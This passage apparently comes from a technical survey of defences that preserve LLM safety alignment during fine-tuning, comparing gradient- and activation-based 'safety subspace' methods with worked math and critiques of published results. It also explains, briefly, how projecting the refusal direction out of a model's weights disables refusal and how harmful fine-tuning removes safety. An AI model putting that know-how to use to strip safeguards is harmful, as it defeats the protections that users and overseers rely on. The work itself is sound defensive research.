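To explain this, they compute an SVD of the refusal gradient in each matrix and measure the share of its squared norm that lies in the top k singular directions, which they call the cumulative energy ratio. They also compare the gradient of one example with the average gradient over their safety set of 256 harmful instructions. If U and Ū hold the output directions of the two gradients, the overlap is ‖UᵀŪ‖_F² divided by the smaller of the two ranks. The overlap is 1 when one subspace contains the other and 0 when they are perpendicular.

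| Model | Energy in top 10 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Overlap with batch, best example | Overlap, weakest of three general examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

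From these figures they conclude that one general refusal is enough to span the safety subspace. They also build a correction directly from the SVD, adding

−αη Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

to the damaged weights, where the sum runs over the top k singular directions, η is the learning rate and α sets the strength. With k = 20, they report, this restores the safety that harmful fine-tuning removed. The correction has a sign, unlike a projection: it moves the weights toward refusal and never away from it.

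### How much of the low rank is arithmetic

A gradient from a short example has low rank whatever the example is about. At each token position t, the layer turns an input xₜ into an output hₜ = Wxₜ. Let δₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to hₜ. The chain rule gives

G = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ.

Each term is a column times a row, which has rank one, so the rank of G cannot exceed the number of token positions. Prompt positions count as well as refusal positions, because the model attends to the prompt when it writes the refusal. The example about security checks has roughly 20 tokens of text, and the chat template may add a few dozen more, so its gradient can have at most about 60 nonzero singular values out of 4,096. The same limit applies to a bread recipe of that length, so we learn little about safety from finding that 20 directions are enough to represent such a gradient.

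By the same bound, the energy ratios in the table cannot describe one short example, because its top 100 directions would hold all the energy. On Llama-2 the top 100 hold 95% and the top 1,000 hold only 99%, which requires more than a thousand token positions. The ratios most likely come from a gradient averaged over many refusals, although Zhang and colleagues define the quantity for a single one. The low rank would then be more informative, since 256 examples contain enough tokens for the gradient to span all 4,096 directions.

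Averaging can still produce low rank merely because the refusals share template markers and a first word. Suppose the gradient from each of 256 refusals is the sum of two parts of equal size, one identical in every example because of this shared text and one unrelated to the other examples. Averaging leaves the shared part intact and reduces the combined squared size of the unrelated parts to 1/256 that of the shared part.

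The overlap scores also need a baseline. Two random subspaces of dimensions r and s in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(r, s)/d. If both subspaces have 20 dimensions and d is 4,096, the expected overlap is about 0.005, so a score of 0.85 is far above chance. If the batch subspace has 2,048 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.5, and if it has full rank, the overlap is 1 for any example. The formula does not specify how many directions to keep, so the scores are hard to interpret without that number.

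### Safety, or the opening words of a refusal?

Of the fourteen refusals that Zhang and colleagues print from their safety set, twelve open with "I cannot", one with "I can't" and one with "I will not". A fine-tuned model that has stopped refusing gives these openings a low probability, but it can easily predict the rest of the refusal once it has the opening. By the p − 1 rule, the first few words should therefore supply most of the loss gradient.

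Several of the study's results fit this reading. Training a badly damaged Llama-2 on one refusal to give personal financial advice, a request that poses little danger, cut its ASR from 95.2% to 15.2%. When the strength α of the rank-20 correction exceeded 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests, as expected if the direction represents refusal rather than recognition of harm. In the study's comparison of defences, ConstrainedSFT, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a response, held Llama-2's ASR at 3.3% after training on database queries, compared with 15.4% without a defence.

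Other results do not fit. If the opening were all that mattered, refusals from every category should work equally well, yet the remaining ASR ranged from 0.6% for an example about illegal activity to 16.4% for one about malware. One of the attacks trained models to refuse first and then answer anyway. A single example still brought Llama-3.1's ASR down from 96.4% to 0.0%, so the repair must have changed what followed the opening. (The example is short, so it may have taught the model to stop after refusing.)

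A fairer test would keep the wording of the refusal fixed and change the request. If refusing a request for a bread recipe gives nearly the same subspace as refusing a request for malware in the same words, the subspace encodes refusal rather than the judgement that a request is harmful. That might be enough for a defence that only has to keep a model refusing, but it could also stop a user from training the model to refuse fewer harmless requests.

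### Gradient surgery

Gradients are also useful during training, when a defence can compare the direction in which the user's data push the weights with the direction that preserves safety. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this with gradient surgery. At every step they compute two gradients over the trained parameters, g_user from the user's task and g_align from a safety loss. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that helps the user's task would raise the safety loss, and they replace the user's gradient with

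g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.

Otherwise they leave it alone. They then update the weights with g′_user + ρ g_align, where ρ is 1 by default.

With g_user = (1, −2) and g_align = (0, 1), the dot product is −2, so the rule gives (1, −2) + 2(0, 1) = (1, 0). This removes the part of the user's gradient that opposed safety and leaves the rest unchanged. If g_user were (1, 2), the dot product would be positive and the rule would keep all of it. Inside and outside projection ignore this sign, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

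In their default test, Yi and colleagues fine-tune Gemma-3-4B-IT with LoRA on 1,000 sentiment classification examples, some of them harmful. With 10% harmful examples, SafeGrad lowered the share of unsafe responses from 51.0% to 3.9% compared with plain fine-tuning, and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.6%. With 25% harmful examples, 4.2% of responses were unsafe with SafeGrad, compared with 37.5% when safety examples were mixed into the data instead.

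The projection itself removes little. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on purely benign data and −0.16 on purely harmful data, so even in the harmful case the projection deletes under 3% of the gradient's squared length. On benign data the two gradients barely conflict on average, so most of the protection would have to come from the added term ρ g_align, which amounts to ordinary safety training alongside the task. A run with that term but no projection would show how much the projection contributes.

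The choice of safety loss strongly affected the results. Yi and colleagues prefer the KL divergence between the original aligned model's predictions and the current model's, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, over the likelihood of a fixed refusal. With ten safety examples, the KL loss gave 4.6% unsafe responses and the refusal likelihood gave 31.5%. The second figure fits poorly with the claim that one refusal spans the safety subspace, although defending a model during harmful training is harder than repairing it afterwards.

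The KL loss has zero gradient at the start of training, when the model being trained is identical to the aligned model. After the weights drift by Δθ, the gradient is approximately FΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix, so a descent step moves the weights back most strongly along the directions where F is largest. Recomputing the gradient during training therefore captures curvature information that a single gradient at the aligned model lacks.

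### Fixed subspaces and moving ones

SafeGrad recomputes one direction at every step, while the one-shot correction computes several directions once. Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) falls between the two. It was introduced in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the one-shot study. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that task gradients span a broader one, and that a single sample is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. SPF removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with the low-rank subspace. Zhang, Hu and colleagues find that safety and task gradients often correlate negatively, whereas Yi and colleagues found almost no correlation on benign data. The two results may be compatible, since a conflict within a few directions can be undetectable in a cosine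 similarity computed over the whole gradient.

Researchers disagree about how long such a subspace stays valid. Springer and colleagues argue that a fixed subspace is only a snapshot, because training curves toward sensitive directions even when it starts perpendicular to them. A model with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Suppose the user's loss is −a − ab and the safety loss is ½λb², which depends only on b. At a = b = 0 the user's gradient is (−1, 0), so training appears harmless. But as a grows, the gradient acquires a component along b. After a short time t, a is about t, b is about t²/2, and the safety loss is about λt⁴/8. Springer and colleagues prove more generally that, early in training, safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

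However, the theorem describes training without projection. In the two-weight model, a fixed rule that removes the b component from every step keeps b at zero. A fixed projection fails if it leaves out sensitive directions or if those directions change as the weights move, and the proof treats the second effect as a minor correction. The argument is a good reason not to trust a check made only at the start of training, but it does not by itself rule out a fixed projector applied at every step.

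Experimental evidence on refreshing comes from a method that reverses the usual roles by protecting a capability subspace from safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce this method, OGPSA, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* to make a model safer without making it less capable. OGPSA computes one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful ones, then removes from each safety update the part that lies in the span of the two. They prove that the remaining update is the steepest way to lower the safety loss without changing either capability loss to first order. They note that this does not guarantee anything about benchmark results.

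In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, safety training with DPO cut accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. What OGPSA preserved depended on how often it refreshed the subspace:

| Subspace refreshed | SimpleQA accuracy | Score for refusing harmful requests (higher is safer) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57% | 63.6 | 73.4% |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49% | 80.6 | 72.4% |
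| Every 5 steps | 3.35% | 72.6 | 72.8% |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91% | 65.0 | 72.9% |
| Never | 1.50% | 65.1 | 74.9% |

The frozen subspace was no better than no projection on SimpleQA but did best on MMLU, so staleness did not hurt on every benchmark. These gradients come from small batches of capability examples, and refreshing them also averages out noise that remains in a single frozen estimate. Staleness may therefore affect a safety subspace differently.

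The choice of examples also mattered. SimpleQA accuracy was 1.94% with only the helpfulness gradient and 3.17% with only the truthfulness gradient. A subspace built from a few gradients protects roughly the behaviour its examples cover, so a safety subspace built from refusals to blunt questions may not protect the model's behaviour under subtler attacks.

### Weighting by Fisher information

If the average refusal gradient vanishes at an aligned model, the Fisher matrix F can still be used, because squared gradients do not cancel. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) takes the m eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U_m, and splits the adapter update ΔW into an alignment-critical part U_mU_mᵀΔW and a remainder for the task. It penalizes the critical part rather than deleting it, by adding λ_A‖F^½ U_mU_mᵀΔW‖_F² to the training loss. Further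 terms regulate the remainder and discourage overlap between the two parts.

In their example, F = diag(9, 1). The penalty on an update (Δ₁, Δ₂) is then 9Δ₁² + Δ₂², so a unit step along the first axis is penalized nine times as much as one along the second. For the matrix products to be defined, F must have one row per output of the layer, which makes it the average of GGᵀ. For a single example, its eigenvectors are the output directions in the SVD of G, which the one-shot study also uses.

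The weak point of this method is that Das and colleagues define F with the gradient of the user's task loss, not a safety loss, so its top eigenvectors are the directions to which the task is most sensitive. They support the link to safety with an experiment on DriftCheck, their set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts, in which even small components of an adapter update along the top eigenvectors markedly reduced the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused. But disturbing a very sensitive direction may damage many behaviours at once, so the experiment doesn't show that these directions are specific to safety. They tested only Llama 3, and they acknowledge that computing F in full is infeasible for large models.

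Springer and colleagues compute a safety Fisher matrix from 100 safe completions. They flatten each weight matrix, compress it to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and find that a few eigenvalues dominate. If each completion supplies one gradient, the Fisher matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so its low rank is also partly due to the small sample, but the sample size does not explain the steep fall among the leading eigenvalues.

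They then use the matrix to predict harm, scoring each fine-tuning run by how far its update moves along high-curvature directions. In two small models, with all weights trained, the score mostly separated harmful data and deceptively harmless-looking data, such as bad medical advice, from benign data. With LoRA, the case that matters for adapter projection, it did not separate them clearly. They suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which make a Fisher matrix computed before training less reliable.

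### What a gradient method needs

Building the subspace from gradients requires access to the model's weights, some safety examples (between one and a few hundred in the work above) and extra backward passes. The extra compute depends mostly on how often the method repeats those passes. In Yi and colleagues' measurements, SafeGrad used about twice the GPU memory-time of plain fine-tuning with the refusal likelihood, and nearly four times as much with the KL loss, which also requires running a frozen copy of the aligned model. OGPSA lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. None of these methods needs a base checkpoint. The one-shot correction can start from a model that has already lost its refusals, which is when the refusal gradient is largest.

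## How is a safety subspace built from activations on harmful and harmless prompts?

Building a safety subspace from activations only requires running prompts through the aligned model and recording each layer's activations, with no base checkpoint, refusal loss or backward pass. Researchers use the name "safety subspace" for two different constructions. A harmful-only construction uses harmful prompts and keeps the directions in which their activations are largest. A contrast construction also uses harmless prompts and keeps the directions in which the two groups' activations differ. The two constructions can produce nearly perpendicular directions in the same layer.

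### A two-coordinate example

Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates and average (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (5, −1) on harmless ones, with little variation within each group. The groups differ only in the second coordinate. The first may reflect what all the prompts share, such as being English questions in a chat format.

The harmful-only construction returns the top singular vector of the harmful activations, which is (5, 1) scaled to unit length, or about (0.98, 0.20). The shared first axis accounts for 96% of this vector's squared length. The contrast construction subtracts one mean from the other to get (0, 2) and returns the second axis, (0, 1).

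Now project each direction out of an adapter update. For simplicity, let the layer's inputs and its outputs both follow these numbers.

| Direction removed | Input side: what the adapter still reads | Output side: where the adapter can still push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-only, (0.98, 0.20) | Nothing on harmful prompts, (0.38, −1.92) on harmless ones | Along (−0.20, 0.98), almost the second axis |
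| Contrast, (0, 1) | (5, 0) on both | Along (1, 0), the shared axis |

On the input side, projecting out the harmful-only direction gives complete protection because the adapter cannot respond to harmful prompts. But this also removes 85% of the squared length of harmless inputs. Projecting out the contrast direction gives no protection there, because harmful and harmless inputs both reach the adapter as (5, 0), so whatever it learns from the user's harmless data also applies to harmful prompts.

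The ranking reverses on the output side. Removing the contrast direction stops the adapter from changing the second coordinate, so harmful prompts keep the value that marks them as harmful. If only the harmful-only direction is removed, the adapter can still add (0.4, −2), which is perpendicular to (5, 1) and moves the harmful mean to (5.4, −1), close to the harmless mean.

SaLoRA uses a harmful-only subspace on the output side, which is the combination that leaves this gap. But it keeps 32 directions, and a harmful-only subspace with enough directions will also include the contrast.

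### SaLoRA: harmful prompts, output side

Li and colleagues designed SaLoRA after an experiment with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on one layer's activations. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell benign prompts from harmful prompts with safe responses, then reused the probes after LoRA fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer, but it stayed close to the original after fine-tuning with SaLoRA. They concluded that LoRA changes the features that trigger refusal.

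Because the probes were fixed, the drop shows that activations moved relative to the old boundary, but not that the model lost the information. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on benign reasoning data, then trained probes on activations from both the original and the fine-tuned versions. A probe for whether the request was harmful still reached 0.98 accuracy after fine-tuning, but a probe for whether the model would refuse fell to the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. In those models, at least, fine-tuning left recognition of harm intact but broke its link to refusal.

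To build the subspace, let X_h be the matrix whose columns are a layer's inputs on harmful prompts with safe responses, so that WX_h holds the layer's original outputs. SaLoRA places a fixed matrix C after the adapter, which then contributes CBA instead of BA. Leaving aside the adapter's starting value, Li and colleagues want this contribution to be perpendicular to the original outputs on harmful prompts. They cannot know A and B before training, so they use the bound

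‖(CBAX_h)ᵀWX_h‖ ≤ ‖BAX_h‖ · ‖CᵀWX_h‖

and choose C to make the last factor small. Setting C = 0 would do that and delete the adapter, so they require C = I − UUᵀ, where U has only 32 columns. The best such U consists of the top 32 left singular vectors of WX_h, a factorisation that the 2024 method ActSVD also uses to locate safety-related weights.

The bound does not limit how large ‖BAX_h‖ can grow during training, and an output change perpendicular to the original outputs can still do damage, as (0.4, −2) does in the example. Whether this matters depends on how much of the contrast direction d, scaled to unit length, lies inside U. Li and colleagues do not report this share, which is ‖Uᵀd‖². The stable probe accuracy suggests that U covered much of what their probes relied on.

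For X_h, SaLoRA uses 70% of AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and tests on the remaining 30%. After Alpaca fine-tuning with rank-32 adapters, a safety classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with SaLoRA and 31.7% with plain LoRA, compared with none before fine-tuning. For a Mistral model, the share was 36.5% with SaLoRA and 71.7% with plain LoRA, compared with 47.8% before fine-tuning. The prompts that define the subspace and the prompts that test it come from the same collection, so these figures are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harm. Results were also close to the original model's when an automatically optimised suffix followed each harmful prompt. Zhang and colleagues, while evaluating GuardSpace, could not reproduce SaLoRA's advantage in their own set-up.

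With LoRA's usual initialisation, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed projection interfering with convergence. The same result would be expected if ordinary tasks also use some of the 32 blocked directions. To improve learning, Li and colleagues start the adapter from the part of W most active on the user's data. With this change, SaLoRA reached an average accuracy of 62.9% at rank 16, against 59.2% for plain LoRA.

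### GuardSpace: harmful prompts, input side

GuardSpace applies the harmful-only construction to a layer's inputs. Zhang and colleagues collect the inputs at the tokens of the harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X and form C = XXᵀ. (They call C a covariance matrix, although they do not subtract the mean.) If q is a unit eigenvector of C with eigenvalue zero, then

qᵀCq = ‖Xᵀq‖² = 0,

so q is perpendicular to every input they collected. These eigenvectors span the null space. With them as the columns of Q̂, the projector is P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ, and PX = 0.

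GuardSpace inserts P between the adapter and its input, so the adapter contributes BAPx. For every collected input,

(W + BAP)X = WX + BA(PX) = WX.

This holds for any B and A, so training can change them without changing the layer's output on these inputs. GuardSpace starts from a nonzero adapter and subtracts its initial contribution, B₀A₀P, from the frozen weights. That term is also zero on X, so the identity still holds.

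If every adapted matrix has its own projector, the guarantee extends through the whole network. The first adapted matrix produces its original outputs on the sampled prompts, so the next receives the same inputs as when X was collected and also produces its original outputs. The fine-tuned model therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as the original model for the first token of its response to a sampled prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover later tokens, because X comes from the prompts alone. SaLoRA includes safe responses in its sample, although its projector gives a weaker guarantee on them. For a harmful prompt outside the sample, protection depends on how much of its activations lies in the span of X.

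In an ablation, the projector accounted for nearly all of the safety improvement. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples and used a classifier to flag unsafe responses.

| Version | Unsafe responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting point, no projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector, usual starting point | 5.2% | 26.2% |
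| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Zhang and colleagues derive the adapter's special starting point from a second construction that uses only harmful prompts. They compute the SVD of WC, treat the components with large singular values as relevant to safety, and initialise the adapter from the 128 components with the smallest singular values. They describe the rest as frozen to preserve safety, but plain LoRA also freezes all of W. An adapter can still override what frozen weights compute, which probably explains why this step achieved so little alone.

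### When no eigenvalue is exactly zero

GuardSpace's identity needs C to have eigenvalues of exactly zero, but with a large sample C may have none. In Llama-2-7B, the input to an attention projection has 4,096 coordinates. If each harmful prompt has 15 tokens, the 520 prompts that GuardSpace uses supply 7,800 vectors, enough to span that space. C would then have full rank, P would be zero and the adapter could learn nothing.

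Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.8% before fine-tuning to 28.0%, so that did not happen. Some vectors may repeat, because the template tokens before the user's message produce the same activations for every prompt. The software may also have counted tiny eigenvalues as zero, though the published definition keeps only eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero and specifies no cutoff.

Any cutoff above zero turns the exact guarantee into a bound. If P keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are below a threshold τ, then

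‖ΔWPX‖_F² ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂² · Σ λᵢ, summed over λᵢ < τ,

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value. If the retained eigenvalues add up to 0.1% of the total, at most about 3% of the length of the harmful inputs (the square root of 0.1%) gets through to the adapter. Yet a direction can be small and still matter. In the example, the coordinate that separates harmful from harmless prompts holds only 1/26 of the harmful mean's squared length. A threshold chosen to preserve 95% of the total could leave such a direction in the "null" space, where the adapter is free to use it.

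The number of prompts matters for the same reason. GuardSpace left 24.8% of responses unsafe with 120 harmful prompts, but 4% to 6% with more than 220. At 15 tokens each, 120 prompts cover at most 1,800 of the 4,096 directions, so many unfamiliar harmful inputs could still reach the adapter. Task accuracy was stable across sample sizes, which again suggests the working null space was larger than the strict definition implies.

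The choice of harmful prompts mattered less. Zhang and colleagues built projectors from AdvBench, OR-Bench, a set they call RealToxicityPrompts (though their list of sources points to SORRY-Bench) and a mixture, and the results differed only mildly. OR-Bench consists largely of harmless requests that sound harmful. If they used those requests, the similar results would suggest that the projector protects the model's response to a broad style of prompt rather than to harm itself. Comparing it with a projector built from ordinary questions would show how much of the protection comes from harmful content.

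### Coupling the projector with an activation penalty

A weight projector holds a layer's response fixed only if the layer's inputs stay fixed. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, build a method called CWAC around this limitation. For a layer that computes y = f(Wh), they approximate the change in output as

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A projector can remove ΔWh₀, the effect of new weights on old inputs. It does nothing about W₀Δh, the effect of old weights on inputs that earlier layers have changed. Conversely, a penalty that holds activations steady on some reference prompts leaves the weights free to respond differently to other prompts. Peng and colleagues conclude that neither constraint is enough alone.

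The strength of this argument depends on which weights training can change. If every trainable matrix has a projector, as in GuardSpace, Δh is zero on the sampled prompts by the layer-to-layer argument above. CWAC projects only one matrix per block, the output matrix of the MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately), but by default it trains the whole model without LoRA. Changes to the other matrices can then alter the projected matrix's inputs, so the gap that Peng and colleagues describe exists in their method. For harmful prompts outside the sample, the gap exists in both methods.

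Their projector closely follows the GuardSpace construction. They collect the inputs to the MLP output matrix while the aligned model refuses harmful prompts, form XXᵀ, keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a small threshold τ, and compute the projector once before training. The threshold allows for the full-rank problem, but their list of hyperparameters omits τ. Using the MLP output matrix also helps, because its input has 11,008 coordinates in Llama-2-7B, compared with 4,096 for an attention projection.

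The algorithm multiplies each weight gradient by the projector. This would keep the total update inside the null space under plain gradient descent, but Peng and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each entry separately and shrinks the weights slightly. Both operations can push the update out of the null space. GuardSpace avoids this by making the projector P part of the layer's computation.

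For the activation penalty, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary. They hope that each feature stands for one concept. About 70% of the autoencoder's 100 million training tokens come from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses, and the rest come from web text. They use harmful prompts to select the 100 features they judge most critical to safety, and during fine-tuning they penalise any change in those features on such prompts.

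They also tested each half of CWAC separately. The figures are the share of responses flagged as unsafe, averaged over three fine-tuning tasks (sentiment classification, news classification and math).

| Model | No defence | Projector only | Activation penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.3% | 31.9% | 23.8% |

The full method clearly beat either half on Gemma, but on Mistral the projector alone was safer. So each half helps, but the results don't support the claim that a defence must have both.

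### Difference in means and the refusal direction

The simplest contrast construction is a difference in means. At a chosen layer and token position, the user averages the activations over a set of harmful prompts to get μ and over a set of harmless prompts to get ν, and takes

s = μ − ν, with ŝ = s/‖s‖.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) made this prominent. According to the summary in *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), erasing one such direction from the activations of many open chat models disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse even benign requests. A direction with these effects is called the refusal direction.

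The erasure can be made permanent by editing the weights. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and replacing every matrix W that writes to this stream with

W′ = (I − ŝŝᵀ)W

stops the model from writing along ŝ. This is outside projection on the output side, applied to the model's own weights, and it removes refusal. Applied to an adapter update, as (I − ŝŝᵀ)ΔW, the same projector keeps the aligned model's refusal signal and stops the adapter from writing over it. It blocks one output direction in 4,096, so the user's task should lose very little. However, it leaves the adapter free to change what later layers read, so that the original weights produce less of ŝ by themselves.

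Abu Shairah and colleagues tested whether strengthening the direction makes models safer. Their method, ROSI, computes ŝ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and changes the writing matrices to W + αŝw̄ᵀ, where w̄ is the average row of W and α sets the strength. In Yi-6B-Chat, refusal of harmful instructions rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with harmless ones fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%. Compliance fell more in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by 7.2 points. The success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Strengthening one direction therefore had a large causal effect on refusal, but it did not stop every jailbreak.

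A difference in means also mixes two properties, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in their content and in whether the model is about to refuse. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues that found that models represent the two separately. Zhu and colleagues avoid the mixture by keeping the request fixed. They pair each of 520 harmful AdvBench prompts with a templated refusal and with a compliant opening, then subtract the average activations of the compliant versions from those of the refusals. The resulting direction cannot encode how harmful the request is, but it may encode the wording of the two templates. Zhu and colleagues list their reliance on one fixed refusal template as a limitation.

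Instead of a hard projection, the method adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, equal to the squared distance that activations have moved along ŝ, averaged over selected layers. Without the penalty, training Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 benign reasoning examples raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 13.3% to 25.3%. With the penalty, the share was 11.3% after training. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 31.3% with the penalty and 35.7% without it.

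The 7B model's activations had moved toward compliance in every layer they examined, which fits a single refusal direction. In the 3B model, the movement was large but changed sign from layer to layer and averaged almost zero, although safety had fallen there too. Such movement is easy to miss in a signed average, which is partly why they squared it in the penalty.

### More than one direction

A difference in means gives only one direction, even if the model represents harm along several. Suppose activations average (5, 1, 0) on requests for violence, (5, 0, 1) on requests for fraud and (5, 0, 0) on harmless requests. With equal numbers of violent and fraudulent requests, the difference in means is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Projecting this direction out of an adapter protects only half the squared length of the violence signal (0, 1, 0). The adapter can still write along (0, 1, −1), making violent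 requests look more like fraudulent ones or the reverse. Taking a separate difference for each type of harm would recover both axes.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, state the general form of this limitation. If safety depends on r independent directions and the difference in means lies among them, the distance between the two subspaces' projectors is

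‖P_estimated − P_true‖_F = √(r − 1),

however many prompts the user collects. They prove that a sparse autoencoder can make the error arbitrarily small, provided that its features match the model's true concepts closely enough. The result follows almost directly from comparing a one-dimensional estimate with a method allowed to return r dimensions, so it is a case against using a single mean difference, not against contrasts in general. The assumption about sparse autoencoders is also a demanding one.

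Wang and colleagues' method, SAILS, compares autoencoder features on safe and unsafe responses and keeps those whose average activation differs most. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds when the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. SAILS reduces these vectors to a smaller orthonormal set and uses that set as the starting value of the adapter matrix B. The adapter starts inside the subspace because SAILS is meant to teach a model safety, whereas a defence for ordinary fine-tuning would project the adapter away from it. The same basis could be used for that projection, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

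Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) extend the mean difference in another way in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, which studies guard models, classifiers that screen the inputs of other models. At each chosen layer, they centre the harmful and benign activations separately, each on its own group's mean, and stack them with up to 32 copies of 5(μ − ν) into one matrix. The top 32 right singular vectors of this matrix form the subspace.

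The 32 copies of μ − ν, each scaled by five, add 32 × 25 = 800 times ‖μ − ν‖² to the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, so the first singular vector will usually be close to the difference in means. The other 31 singular vectors come mostly from variation within the groups. They make the subspace broader than the difference in means alone, but they may reflect topic or phrasing rather than what separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

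Hossain and colleagues penalise movement inside the subspace during fine-tuning, weighting each direction by what they call its Fisher information. For a direction u, they calculate this as the average of (u · h)², which measures how large the activation h is along u, not how sensitive the output is to changes along u. If both axes of the two-coordinate example were in the subspace, the averages would be 25 for the shared axis and 1 for the contrast. The loss squares these weights, so it would penalise a step along the shared axis 625 times as heavily as an equal step along the contrast, which would more than undo the amplification.

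After benign fine-tuning on 2,000 Alpaca examples, Granite Guardian, one of the guard models tested, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to none, and recovered to 75% with the penalty. That test had only 20 prompts and identified refusals by keyword. The collapsed model also gave identical average activations for harmful and benign prompts and produced neither refusals nor harmful answers, so it may have broken entirely rather than lost only its safety. The evidence from WildGuard, another guard model, is better. Its attack success rate (ASR), as judged by a second guard model, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and was 3.6% with the penalty.

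A harmful-only construction can also include a contrast with the user's own data. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, collect layer outputs on the fine-tuning task and on pairs of harmful questions and refusals, 256 samples of each, and compute

ΔCov = (1 − β) Cov_task − β Cov_harmful.

The adapter starts with the eigenvectors of the largest eigenvalues as its output directions, so that it writes where the task is active and the refusals are not. In the two-coordinate example, with a task average of (5, −1) and no other variation, β = 0.5 gives the direction (0.71, −0.71) and β = 0.9 gives (0.24, −0.97). As β grows, the direction approaches the perpendicular to the harmful mean. SaLoRA's projection still lets the adapter write in that direction when it keeps too few directions, whereas this initialization places the adapter along it.

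In a single run that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, 0.0% of answers were fully harmful with SC-LoRA at β = 0.9, compared with 2.4% with plain LoRA and 1.2% before fine-tuning. The test had 330 questions, so SC-LoRA and plain LoRA differed by eight answers. SC-LoRA also trains B after choosing its starting value, so the adapter can leave the chosen subspace.

### Tokens, layers and missing harms

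Published constructions disagree about where in the text to read the activations.

| Source | Prompts | Activations used |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (SaLoRA) | About 300 harmful, with safe responses | Layer outputs |
| Zhang and colleagues (GuardSpace) | 520 harmful | Layer inputs, all prompt tokens |
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | 50 harmful, 50 harmless | Residual stream, usually the last prompt token |
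| Zhu and colleagues | 520 harmful, each with a refusal and a compliant reply | Last token of the conversation |
| Hossain and colleagues | 38 harmful, 20 benign (without repeats) | Last prompt token |
| Luo and colleagues | 256 harmful with refusals, 256 from the task | Layer outputs, summed over all tokens |

The last prompt token is a natural choice for a contrast because the model has processed the whole request by then and is about to begin its answer. It would be a poor choice for a null-space guarantee, since the adapter could still change the activations at every earlier token, which the model attends to when it answers. Including all tokens covers those positions but adds many vectors for ordinary words and formatting, which makes a harmful-only subspace less specific. Summing over tokens gives long texts more weight. If the activations point in similar directions, a sum over 200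 tokens is about ten times as long as a sum over 20 and contributes about a hundred times as much to the covariance. In SC-LoRA, long dialogues therefore outweigh short refusals even at β = 0.5, which nominally balances them.

If the harmful prompts use the chat template and the harmless ones do not, the difference in mean activations will also include the effect of the template.

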